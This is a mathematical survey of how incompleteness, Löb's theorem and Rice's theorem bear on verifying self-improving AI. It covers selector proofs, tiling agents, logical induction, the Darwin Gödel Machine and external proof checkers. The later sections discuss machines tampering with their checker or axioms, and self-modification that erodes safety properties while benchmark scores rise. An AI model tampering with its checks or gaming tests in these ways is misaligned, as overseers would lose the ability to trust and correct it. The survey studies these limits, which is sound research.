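Pudlák found proofs whose length is at most a fixed power of n. If that power were 3, for example, ruling out contradictions of up to 100 symbols would take on the order of a million symbols. A proof with n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols, and T can define truth for formulas of that size, just as PA can for formulas with a limited number of quantifiers. T can then use the definition to show, without listing the proofs, that none of them ends with 0 = 1. The definition gets longer as n increases, and in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) Pudlák explains that the hard part is estimating how long the definition and the proofs about it become. His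 original result was for certain theories with finitely many axioms, but Grobner notes that it also gives polynomial bounds for PA and ZF.

Harvey Friedman and Pudlák proved a lower bound. For some fixed ε > 0 and all large enough n, every proof of Con(T, n) in T has at least n^ε symbols. The length of the shortest proof therefore lies between two fixed powers of n.

The lower bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's sentence, "this sentence has no proof with n symbols or fewer". If T had a proof that short, the sentence would be false and T could refute it by a direct check of the proof, so T would be inconsistent. T does prove the sentence, but only with a longer proof. A very short proof that T has no short contradictions would lead to a short proof of this sentence, which is impossible.

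*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) derives the second incompleteness theorem from this bound. Suppose T proved "for every n, Con(T, n)". It could then prove Con(T, n) for any particular n by substituting n into the general statement. This would lengthen the proof only by the digits of n, whose number grows like the logarithm of n. For large n, the whole proof would be shorter than the n^ε that the bound requires, so T cannot prove the general statement.

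Pudlák's proofs give little reassurance to a person who doubts that T is consistent, because they are proofs in T, and an inconsistent T would prove Con(T, n) too. Proofs of the same statements in a weaker system that the person already trusts may be far longer.

The polynomial bound also seems to fail for stronger systems. Pudlák conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs that T + Con(T) is free of short contradictions. The known proofs amount to a brute-force search. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov, 2017) shows, however, that PA has polynomial-length proofs that PA plus "slow consistency" is free of short contradictions. Slow consistency is a weakened form of Con(PA) that PA still cannot prove.

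### Artemov's proof for each derivation

As Pudlák describes in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), a program can write out his proof of Con(T, n) for any n, and a weak system of arithmetic proves that the program always succeeds. Artemov argues that such a program, together with a proof that it works, amounts to a proof of consistency. He published the first version of this argument in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) and the latest in a survey, *Provability of Consistency* (2026).

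According to Artemov, Hilbert understood the consistency of PA as an endless series of claims, one for each number n, that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1. To prove such a series, Artemov uses a *selector proof*, which has two parts. The selector is a program that takes n and writes a proof in PA of the nth claim. The verifier is a single ordinary proof in PA that the selector succeeds for every n.

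Given the code of a proof d, Artemov's selector works as follows:

1. It finds the greatest complexity of any formula in d, measured by how "for every" and "there is" alternate.
2. It writes out a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity.
3. It proves that every line of d is true by this definition, because the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth.
4. It proves that 0 = 1 is not true by this definition.
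5. It concludes that 0 = 1 is not a line of d.

The construction is mechanical, and PA can prove that it always gives a valid proof. So PA proves "for every n, PA proves that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". PA does not prove Con(PA), which is the same statement without "PA proves that".

Mathematicians already accept proofs of this kind. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024) gives the example of complete induction, which lets a proof that x has a property assume that all smaller numbers have it. Like PA's induction axioms, the principle consists of a separate statement for each formula. A textbook gives a recipe that produces a proof for each formula, and on that basis people say that PA proves complete induction. Artemov argues that if such a recipe counts as a proof of complete induction, one should also count as a proof of consistency.

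*Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025) explains why Gödel's theorem does not rule out the construction. Each proof the selector produces uses finitely many axioms, but the proofs need more induction as the formulas in d become more complex. The logician Elijah Gadsby showed that if one finite set of axioms were enough for all these proofs, PA would also prove the general statement. Gödel's theorem therefore rules out selectors whose proofs all use one finite set of axioms, but not Artemov's. Grobner extends the method to ZF.

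### Whether this counts as proving consistency

The comparison with complete induction is imperfect, because PA has a single sentence for its consistency, Con(PA). Artemov replies that Con(PA) is too strong, because in some models of PA it also covers infinite numbers. One of these may satisfy the definition of a code for a proof of 0 = 1, but Artemov considers such a number irrelevant to consistency. The survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) also describes Con(PA) as stronger than the original notion of consistency for this reason.

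In *Forward*, part of the mailing-list discussion, Heck (2019) asks what it could mean to understand Con(PA) other than under its standard interpretation, as a statement about the ordinary numbers. Under that interpretation, it means that no proof in PA ends with 0 = 1. Heck's point seems right. The infinite numbers explain why PA cannot prove Con(PA), but they do not change what it means. If they did, "this program never deletes the file" would also mean more than it appears to.

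Heck (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, also disputed the novelty of Artemov's work, objecting that logicians already knew that every proof in PA uses a limited part of PA, and that PA can prove each such part consistent. Andrzej Mostowski had published the second fact in 1952. Artemov answers that Mostowski's theorem is a result about PA from outside, whereas his own verifier shows within PA that an explicit program writes the required proofs.

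A more damaging objection is that inconsistent systems pass the test too. Heck showed that a weak system of arithmetic proves the following for every theory T that contains Q: for each n, T proves that n is not the code of a contradiction in T. If T is consistent, it can prove each case by calculation, and if T is inconsistent, it proves everything. The result therefore holds even for PA with the added axiom 0 = 1.

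Artemov replied in 2019 that Heck had analysed a notion that Artemov had rejected. His 2024 paper describes a "fake" selector that works along the lines of Heck's argument. It checks whether n is the code of a contradiction and, if so, uses the contradiction to prove that n is not one. Artemov accepts that this program meets the formal definition of a selector proof, but he excludes it because its output gives no reason to think that n is not a contradiction. A genuine consistency proof, he says, must also be a convincing argument in ordinary mathematics.

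But Artemov's own selector also works for an inconsistent system. He extends it to every theory T in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, without assuming that T is consistent. Let T be PA plus the axiom 0 = 1, and let d be the one-line proof consisting of this axiom. T proves that the line is true, because it is an axiom, and also proves that 0 = 1 is not true. The selector therefore produces a valid proof in T that 0 = 1 is not a line of d, even though it is the only line.

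In his 2026 survey, Artemov answers that the ordinary mathematical argument fails if T is inconsistent, and that the formal version only certifies that the argument uses no assumptions from outside T. He adds that the usual view also relies on informal judgement, since people reject Rosser's version of consistency because they think it does not really express consistency. Both points are fair, but they mean that the argument persuades only people who already accept PA's axioms as true, and those people can infer that PA is consistent because no contradiction is true. Artemov says that the value of such a proof depends on how much one trusts T. He sees the benefit as avoiding an endless series of stronger systems, each needed to prove the last one consistent.

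In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) takes no side in the dispute but shows exactly how much the formal part establishes. A theory T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent if and only if T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". T proves this trivially when W is T itself, but PA cannot prove it when W is PA + Con(PA), so PA has no selector proof that this stronger system is consistent. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had each noticed this limit in 2019.

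Artemov claims in his survey that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves, because trust in a theory's consistency reduces to checking one finite certificate. But a checker would also accept the corresponding certificate for PA plus 0 = 1, which is inconsistent, so its acceptance doesn't show whether the machine's axioms are consistent.

Selector proofs could still be useful for claims about programs. Suppose ZFC has a selector proof that a program never deletes a file. For each n, the selector produces a proof that the program has not deleted the file within n steps. The verifier's conclusion, that all these proofs are valid, is also a "never" statement, since a checker can test each one. If ZFC is consistent, the conclusion is true, so ZFC proves each case, and each case is true. Anyone who accepts an ordinary ZFC proof that the program never deletes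 the file already relies on ZFC being consistent, so they can accept the selector proof without assuming anything more. Gadsby's result implies that they could then accept every "never" statement that ZFC can derive from Con(ZFC), including some that ZFC cannot prove in the ordinary way. For example, they could accept that a program which deletes the file only if it finds a contradiction in ZFC will never delete it.

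## Machines that rely on their own proofs

Anyone who relies on a ZFC proof that a program never deletes a file assumes that if ZFC proves the claim, the claim is true. A machine that builds other machines may need to make the same assumption about proofs nobody has written yet. Logicians call this assumption a *reflection principle* and write it as □P → P, meaning "if P has a proof, then P". In 1955 Martin Löb showed that a system can prove □P → P only for statements P that the system proves anyway.

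### Löb's theorem

Let T be a system, such as PA or ZFC, whose provability predicate □ meets the derivability conditions D1, D2 and D3 used in the proof of the second incompleteness theorem. Löb's theorem states that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

Suppose that T proves □P → P. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then P". T then proves each of the following:

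1. L ↔ (□L → P), by the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □L → □(□L → P), from line 2 by D2.
4. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 3 by D2.
5. □L → □□L, by D3.
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → P, from line 6 and the assumption □P → P.
8. L, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □L, from line 8 by D1.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem if we take P to be 0 = 1. Con(T) means that 0 = 1 has no proof in T. If T proved this, it would also prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof in T, then 0 = 1", because it would have proved that the "if" part is false. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1. So a consistent T doesn't prove Con(T).

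Löb's theorem also answers a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. T proves □H → H by the construction of H, so by Löb's theorem T proves H.

Programs that reason about each other can use Löb's theorem to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An idealised program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each program's choice depends on what PA can prove about the other's. Let C be the statement "both cooperate". If PA proves C, both programs cooperate. PA can prove this implication, so it proves □C → C. By Löb's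 theorem, PA then proves C, so the two copies cooperate.

A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some maximum length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of at most k symbols, and two copies of a similar program still cooperate once k is large enough.

### An agent that wants to build a successor

In a 2013 paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what Löb's theorem means for self-improving machines. They wanted agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky announced the paper in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

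Suppose an agent guards a file. It takes an action b only after finding a proof in T of Safe(b), the statement that b never leads to the file's deletion. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. Building is also an action, so the agent needs a proof that building is safe. The natural argument has four steps:

1. The successor takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T of Safe(b).
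2. So if the successor takes action b, then □Safe(b).
3. If □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
4. So everything the successor does is safe, and building it is safe.

The agent can prove the first two steps by reading the successor's code. Step 3 is the reflection principle, and the agent needs it for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves step 3 only for actions that T already proves safe. The agent could prove the actions safe one at a time, but then it would have to work them out in advance, and a successor is useful because it finds actions the agent hasn't considered.

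We can also see directly that T cannot prove step 3 for all actions at once. T can presumably prove that some action, such as deleting the file immediately, is unsafe. For that action, step 3 implies that T has no proof that deleting the file immediately is safe. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if T proved that some statement has no proof in T, it would prove its own consistency.

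If T is sound, all the successor's actions are safe, and a person who believes that T is sound can see this. The agent can't prove it within T, and it couldn't do so for an exact copy of itself either. If the successor hands over its proof before each action, the agent can check the proof and derive Safe(b) for itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegation is harder because the agent has to affirm in general every such judgement that the successor might make.

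The problem can also arise without arithmetic. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists often describe agents with logics in which □P means "the agent knows P" or "the agent believes P". The logic S4 assumes □P → P for every P, and KD45 assumes that the agent does not believe a contradiction. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences, and proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

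### Successors with weaker axioms

One remedy is to give each successor weaker axioms than its builder. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC plus Con(ZFC), and let each later system add an axiom stating that the previous one is consistent. Safe(b) is a "never" statement, and a consistent system containing Q proves no false "never" statements. T₁ can prove this about ZFC, so it can prove step 3 for a successor that uses ZFC. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can therefore build one that uses T₉₉, which can build one that uses T₉₈, and so on.

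One drawback is that every rewrite, however trivial, uses up a level. An agent that is down to ZFC can approve only a successor with a weaker system, such as PA. The designers could keep any machine from running out of levels by starting at level 10¹⁰⁰, which takes few symbols to describe. A greater drawback is that no agent can approve a successor with stronger axioms than its own, even if there are good reasons to adopt them.

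Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also describes two infinite sequences of agents. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power.

One way to get such a sequence is to count down from x, the code of the first contradiction in ZFC. Consider the chain of statements "PA is consistent", "PA plus the first statement is consistent", and so on. The nth agent uses PA plus the axiom that if x exists, then the first x − n statements in the chain are true. If ZFC is consistent, x doesn't exist, so every agent's axiom is true and the countdown never ends. Each agent can prove that the next one's axioms are consistent by considering two cases. If x exists, the next agent assumes one statement fewer, and the extra statement supplies the proof of consistency. If x doesn't exist, ZFC is consistent, and ZFC proves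 everything the next agent assumes. But all these agents have to work with a system far weaker than ZFC.

The parametric version lets every generation use the same system. It adds a symbol κ to PA, which stands for an unspecified number, and changes the agent's goal to "the file survives the next κ steps". For each formula φ, it also adds the axiom "if κ > 0 and this system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)". If the successor proves that its action keeps the file safe for κ steps, the agent can conclude that the file is safe for κ − 1 steps after the successor acts. The successor acts one step later than the agent, so κ − 1 steps are enough to meet the agent's goal.

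These axioms are true for every value of κ. If κ is 0, they hold trivially, so everything the system proves is true for κ = 0. It follows that the axioms are true for κ = 1, then for κ = 2, and so on. People outside the system can conclude that the file is safe forever, but the agent cannot. It can't even prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, it would have the ordinary reflection principle for every statement that doesn't contain κ, and by Löb's theorem the system would be inconsistent.

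Both methods work for "never" goals, but "eventually" goals cause a new problem. Suppose each agent could prove that if it left the job of starting a pump to its successor, the pump would eventually start. Every agent could then leave the job to the next one, and the pump would never start, although each agent had proved that it would. An endless chain of sound systems therefore cannot allow this kind of trust.

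### Probability in place of proof

Löb's theorem is about proof, so it might not apply to a machine that requires only high probability. The first attempt at this approach started from a related theorem by Tarski, that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the codes of the true sentences. If there were such a formula, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true.

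Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with a function P that assigns every sentence a probability, in a language that can describe P itself. They required that if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b" has probability 1. The liar sentence becomes a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < ½". If P(G) were below ½, the sentence "P(G) < ½" would have probability 1, and so would G. If P(G) were above ½, G would have probability 0. So P(G) is exactly ½. This causes no contradiction, because the requirement gives probability 1 to P(G) being within any given margin of ½, but doesn't settle whether P(G) is just below ½.

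They proved that such a function exists. In *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that hosted the work, called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. But the proof doesn't provide a program to compute the function. And although the function gives good information about its own value for any single sentence, an agent with a successor needs a general statement that covers all the sentences the successor might come to accept.

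The self-knowledge also has to remain approximate. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the rule that if a sentence has probability 1, then the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. Take a sentence λ equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". If λ had probability 1, then by the rule "λ has probability 1" would too. That claim is equivalent to the negation of λ, so λ and its negation would both have probability 1, which is impossible. So λ does not have probability 1. But this is what λ states, so we have proved λ. Anything we can prove should have probability 1, so the rule leads to a contradiction.

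*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that no method definable in arithmetic, and therefore no computable method, can assign probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic in a way that respects the ordinary natural numbers. If one could, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for handling uncertainty about calculations that a computer can run, at least in principle. Ordinary probability theory does not allow such uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows logically from any true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A consequence must be at least as probable as the statement it follows from, so a perfect reasoner would have to be certain of the digit without calculating it.

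A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them every day, while a slow program proves theorems one by one. Garrabrant and his colleagues treat the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a probability of 50% means anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The prices count as good if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if no efficient method predicts late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents, because otherwise a trader could profit by repeatedly buying or selling such shares.

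Traders also force the inductor to believe in the consistency of its own theory, one bounded claim at a time. Let f be any function that a program can compute, however fast it grows. The claim for day n is that the theory has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer. If the theory is consistent, all these claims are true, and an exhaustive check would eventually prove each one. A trader who bought shares in them whenever they were cheap would always be paid in the end, so the price has to approach $1, long before anyone could carry out the checks. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, describes this as learning to trust the "finitary consistency" of the theory.

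The second incompleteness theorem still applies to the unbounded claim that PA is consistent, Con(PA). An inductor's probability for a sentence approaches 0 or 1 only if its theory refutes or proves that sentence. PA does neither for Con(PA), so an inductor that works from PA settles on a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The high probability it assigns to bounded consistency also depends on the theory being consistent, so that probability could not reassure someone who doubts the axioms.

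The method is relevant to successors because inductors learn to trust their own future probabilities more than their present ones. Roughly, an inductor's present probability for a sentence, given that its later probability will be above 90%, is already about 90% or more. This resembles a reflection principle, but it is approximate and improves only with time. Garrabrant and his colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses its resources poorly and doesn't choose actions. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so they can't show whether a machine's judgement is reliable today.

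### Agents that weigh their successors' choices

More recent work no longer requires an agent to prove its actions safe. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would preserve themselves. *Understanding Trust* sketches conditions under which they do. Its agents use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

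The conditions are demanding. For example, the agent must know which choice its future self will judge best. According to the unsigned working notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an error in predicting that choice carries over to the final result without growing, although this doesn't guarantee that the agent will preserve itself.

Small risks still add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, a machine that rewrites itself a million times has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. This is the strongest reason for wanting proofs, since a proof from true axioms adds no such risk, however many times the machine rewrites itself.

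### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite would increase expected utility. It starts with a program for some task, a description of its own code, and axioms about its hardware, its environment and the utility it should collect. Part of the machine searches for such a proof, and when it finds one, the machine makes the change. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

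Some rewrites require no reflection principle. For example, the machine might replace a sorting routine with a faster one after proving that both always give the same output. Replacing the proof searcher is harder. The machine can prove that a new searcher finds the same proofs sooner, but showing that this raises its utility seems to require assuming that the proofs' conclusions are true.

The machine also misses good rewrites. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study programs that score 1 if they halt with the right answer and 0 otherwise. A proof that a new program is better must show that the old program scores 0, which may mean showing that it never halts. No sound proof system can prove every true statement of this kind, so a machine that accepts only proven improvements misses infinitely many others.

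The more immediate difficulty was that nobody could build a useful machine of this kind. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that no version was feasible until agents based on large language models appeared, and these agents do not use the proofs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing because, they argue, it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to a real AI system is beneficial. An extra testing tool, for instance, might help a coding agent in one setting and confuse it in another.

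The system starts with one coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent studies the record of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. If the new version can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise, the system tests it and adds it to the archive. Weak versions stay in the archive because they may lead to better ones later. On one benchmark, the final agent's ancestors included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

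Zhang and her colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two coding benchmarks. SWE-bench tasks require fixes to existing Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. They also tried the best agents with other language models and on the benchmark those agents had not trained for.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
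| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The gains came from changes to the agents' tools and working methods. For example, later agents could view selected lines of a file and replace particular strings, while the first agent could only view or replace the whole file. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and chose the best. Two comparison systems did worse. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon slowed. The other kept only the latest version, so one bad change held back every later version.

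The results with other models and benchmarks are good evidence that the improvements were more than tricks for passing one test. But the winner's score on the test used to select it tends to overstate its ability. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, the score rose from 14% to 38%, a larger gain than on the full benchmark.

Zhang and her colleagues acknowledge several limits. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and was expensive, and the result fell short of the best closed-source systems. The agents rewrote their tools and working methods, but not the language model or the procedure that selects parent agents. The method also assumes that agents that score better on coding tests are better at improving themselves. Zhang and her colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents, which ran in isolated environments with time limits. But they warn that if the benchmarks leave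 out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could worsen those properties with each generation.

Moser and his colleagues prove that something like this can happen without any cheating. For example, a program might solve all ten tasks in a test but always exceed the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update passes the test, making the program fast enough on one task but wrong on another. After five updates, the score has risen to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional check with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

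Later systems still rely on testing, and they can edit more of themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent with a measure based on all its descendants. Another system, Hyperagents, can also rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when the improvement procedure changes, people must recheck any guarantee they established for the old one.

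### A checker outside the machine

In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, no machine has to certify its successor. The checker and its axioms stay the same, and the checker only compares symbols, so it never uses □P → P. People take the step from "proved" to "true" when they decide to rely on ZFC. A program written by the millionth generation of AI is submitted with a ZFC proof to the same checker, and people have to assume no more than they did for the first generation. One might therefore object that Löb's theorem is a problem for an unusual design that nobody needs to build.

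Defenders of the research on successors reply that nobody can foresee how the millionth program will work, so the designers have to argue in general that it will be safe because of the way it came about, and this argument uses the reflection principle. They are right, but the designers can make the argument in ZFC plus Con(ZFC) instead of ZFC alone. This stronger theory proves that if the checker accepts a proof of a "never" statement, the statement is true, for every program in every generation. Anyone who relies on the checker for "never" statements already assumes Con(ZFC).

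So the objection is largely correct, provided the checker stays fixed. Each program's specification must forbid it from running new code without the checker's approval and from tampering with the checker, its axioms or the specifications. *Paradoxes of rational agency* likewise mentions restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. Some changes to the checker are harmless. If a machine writes a faster checker, it can prove in ZFC, without a reflection principle, that the new one accepts a proof only when the old one would.

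Löb's theorem matters when a machine proposes replacing ZFC with stronger axioms. A checker that uses ZFC cannot certify that the new axioms are consistent, because ZFC would then prove its own consistency. If a safe and useful program has no safety proof in ZFC, the machine can propose an axiom that would supply one, but people have to decide whether to believe the axiom.

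## Whether a machine can decide which programs are safe

Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, whoever submits a program must also supply a proof that it is safe. Nobody would need to supply proofs if a machine could correctly tell whether any given program is safe, but the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no such machine is possible. Several recent papers use his theorem, or Gödel's, to argue that nobody can verify advanced AI.

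### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a given behavioral property and others lack it, no program can determine, for every program, whether it has that property. A property is behavioral if it depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. "Halts on every input" and "never outputs a command to delete the file" are both behavioral. "Has fewer than 100 lines" is not, because two programs can do the same thing and differ in length. A machine can check that property by counting the lines.

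The standard proof, which Gumbau Mezquita (2026) reproduces in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, relies on the halting problem. Let L be a program that loops for ever and outputs nothing. Suppose L lacks the property. (If L has it, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Choose any program S that has the property. Now take a program p and an input w, and write a new program M that does two things with any input y:

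1. It runs p on w and ignores the result.
2. It runs S on y.

If p halts on w, M gives the same outputs as S, so it has the property. If p doesn't halt on w, M never gets past the first step, so it outputs nothing, like L, and lacks the property. A machine that could always decide whether M has the property could therefore always decide whether p halts on w, and Turing proved that no machine can do this.

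If being safe means never deleting the file, M can simulate p on w without giving p access to the real file, and delete the file if the simulation halts. M is therefore safe if and only if p never halts on w.

Despite Rice's theorem, a machine with unlimited time can identify any unsafe program by running it on more and more inputs for more and more steps until it deletes the file. But the machine can't recognise all the safe programs, even by searching for proofs, because every consistent formal system containing Q leaves some of them without a safety proof. Any method for deciding safety must therefore either be wrong about some programs or leave some undecided.

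### A program that is easy to prove safe

The theorem does not show that any particular program is hard to judge. Consider a heater with a dial that must never go above 10, controlled by this program:

1. Set the level to 0.
2. Wait for a request.
3. If the request is "up" and the level is below 10, add 1 to the level.
4. If the request is "down" and the level is above 0, subtract 1 from the level.
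5. Set the heater to the level and go back to line 2.

The program runs forever, and there are infinitely many sequences of requests, so testing can't cover them all. But PA can prove the program safe with a short induction. The level is 0 when the program first reaches line 2. If the level is at most 10 at line 2, it is still at most 10 at line 5, because line 3 adds 1 only when the level is below 10 and line 4 never raises it. So the level is never above 10.

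A small addition makes the program much harder to judge. Suppose that on each pass it also checks whether the next even number is the sum of two primes, and sets the heater to 11 if it is not. The heater is now safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody knows whether it is. But nobody who wanted to control a heater would add this check, because the program controls the heater without it.

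Many arguments that AI is unverifiable overlook this difference between every program and a chosen program. An early and much-cited example is *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2021). According to Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, the 2021 paper used the halting problem and Rice's theorem to show that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system would harm people or could be contained. The mathematics does not depend on superintelligence, since M was dangerous without being intelligent. The same theorem applies to the programs on a 1950s computer, and nobody at the time concluded that it was impossible to prove anything about a program.

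### Systems that may answer "don't know"

Since no method can be right about every program, a reliable one must be able to abstain. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, find the same need in ordinary arithmetic. In one of their examples, a patient needs a certain total dose of a drug in the shortest time and has two treatments, each delivering it at a fixed rate. The answer is to use the faster treatment. The problem becomes hard when the question gives each rate as a program that prints its digits, because 0.999… and 1.000… are the same number. For any choice of one wording per problem, some AI answers all the chosen questions correctly. But an AI that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often.

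The reason is that one can build a question that a given AI can't answer correctly. The two programs in the question print identical digits while running the AI on that same question. As soon as the AI recommends a treatment, the programs change their later digits slightly so that the other treatment is faster. The question has to contain a copy of the AI, but Bastounis and colleagues calculate that it need be only about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's own code if the programs are written in MATLAB. The construction doesn't work against an AI that can answer "I don't know".

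Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, ask what such an AI must leave unanswered. They prove that an AI system cannot have all three of the following properties:

- It is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct. It may always answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate. They may rely on a proof, on tests or on nothing much, and they may be mistaken.
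- It is *human-level* if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. If the system answers at random, any chance above zero of giving the right answer is enough.

Call the system A, and suppose for now that it always produces an answer and always gives the same answer to the same question. Let G be a program that runs A on the question "Does G always halt?" If A outputs "yes", G loops forever. Otherwise G halts. (G can refer to its own text by the same method as Gödel's sentence.) A would be wrong to output "yes", so if A is accurate, it doesn't, and G halts. People who trust A can therefore conclude that G always halts, but A can't give that answer.

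This G would run for ever if A did, and it would behave unpredictably if A answered at random. The full proof avoids both problems by having G check records of A's work instead of running A. G takes two inputs, a program P and a record T. It stops unless T is a correct step-by-step record of A examining P that ends with the verdict "P always halts". If T is such a record, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns the word "Not" followed by P's output. Checking a record always ends, and if A is accurate, every program it has approved halts. So G always halts. Now suppose some record T showed A approving G. Given the inputs G and T, G would have to return "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible. So no such record exists, and A has no chance of approving G.

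The argument also works for safety, provided that A always produces an answer and does nothing harmful while it runs. Let R be a program that runs A on the question "Does R ever delete the file?" and deletes the file only if A outputs "never". An accurate A cannot output "never", because R would then delete the file. R is therefore safe, but A can't certify it. R closely resembles the program E from the proof of the first incompleteness theorem, which searched a formal system's proofs for a statement about E itself and then did the opposite of what the statement said.

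### Time limits and probabilities

Panigrahy and Sharan show that a version of the problem remains for real computers, which have limited time. For a time limit of N steps, let H be a program that runs A on the question "Does H halt within N steps?" H halts if A outputs "no" and loops forever otherwise. If A is accurate, H does not halt within N steps, because H halts only after A outputs "no", and that output is correct. This proof is a few lines long, however large N is. But if A output "no" well before the limit, H would halt before the limit too, making the answer false. So A must run for nearly N steps or output "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan turn this into a result about finding routes. For any N, there is a network of N points in which people who trust A can quickly prove that no route joins two particular points, while A needs nearly N steps to reach the same conclusion.

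They also relax accuracy to a form of *calibration*. Suppose A is randomized and outputs "halts" for a given program with probability p. A is calibrated if, for every program with p above 0, the program's own probability of halting is within 0.25 of p, and the same holds for "does not halt". This is stricter than a weather forecaster's calibration, which concerns averages over many days, because it applies to each program separately.

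The program that defeats a calibrated A runs A on its own code repeatedly until it can tell with 99% confidence whether p is above or below one half. It then loops forever if p seems to be above one half and halts if p seems to be below.

| Probability that A outputs "halts" | Probability that the program halts | Could A be calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Above ½ | At most 1% | No |
| Exactly ½ | At most 10% | No |
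| Below ½ but above 0 | At least 99% | No |
| 0 | At least 99% | Yes |

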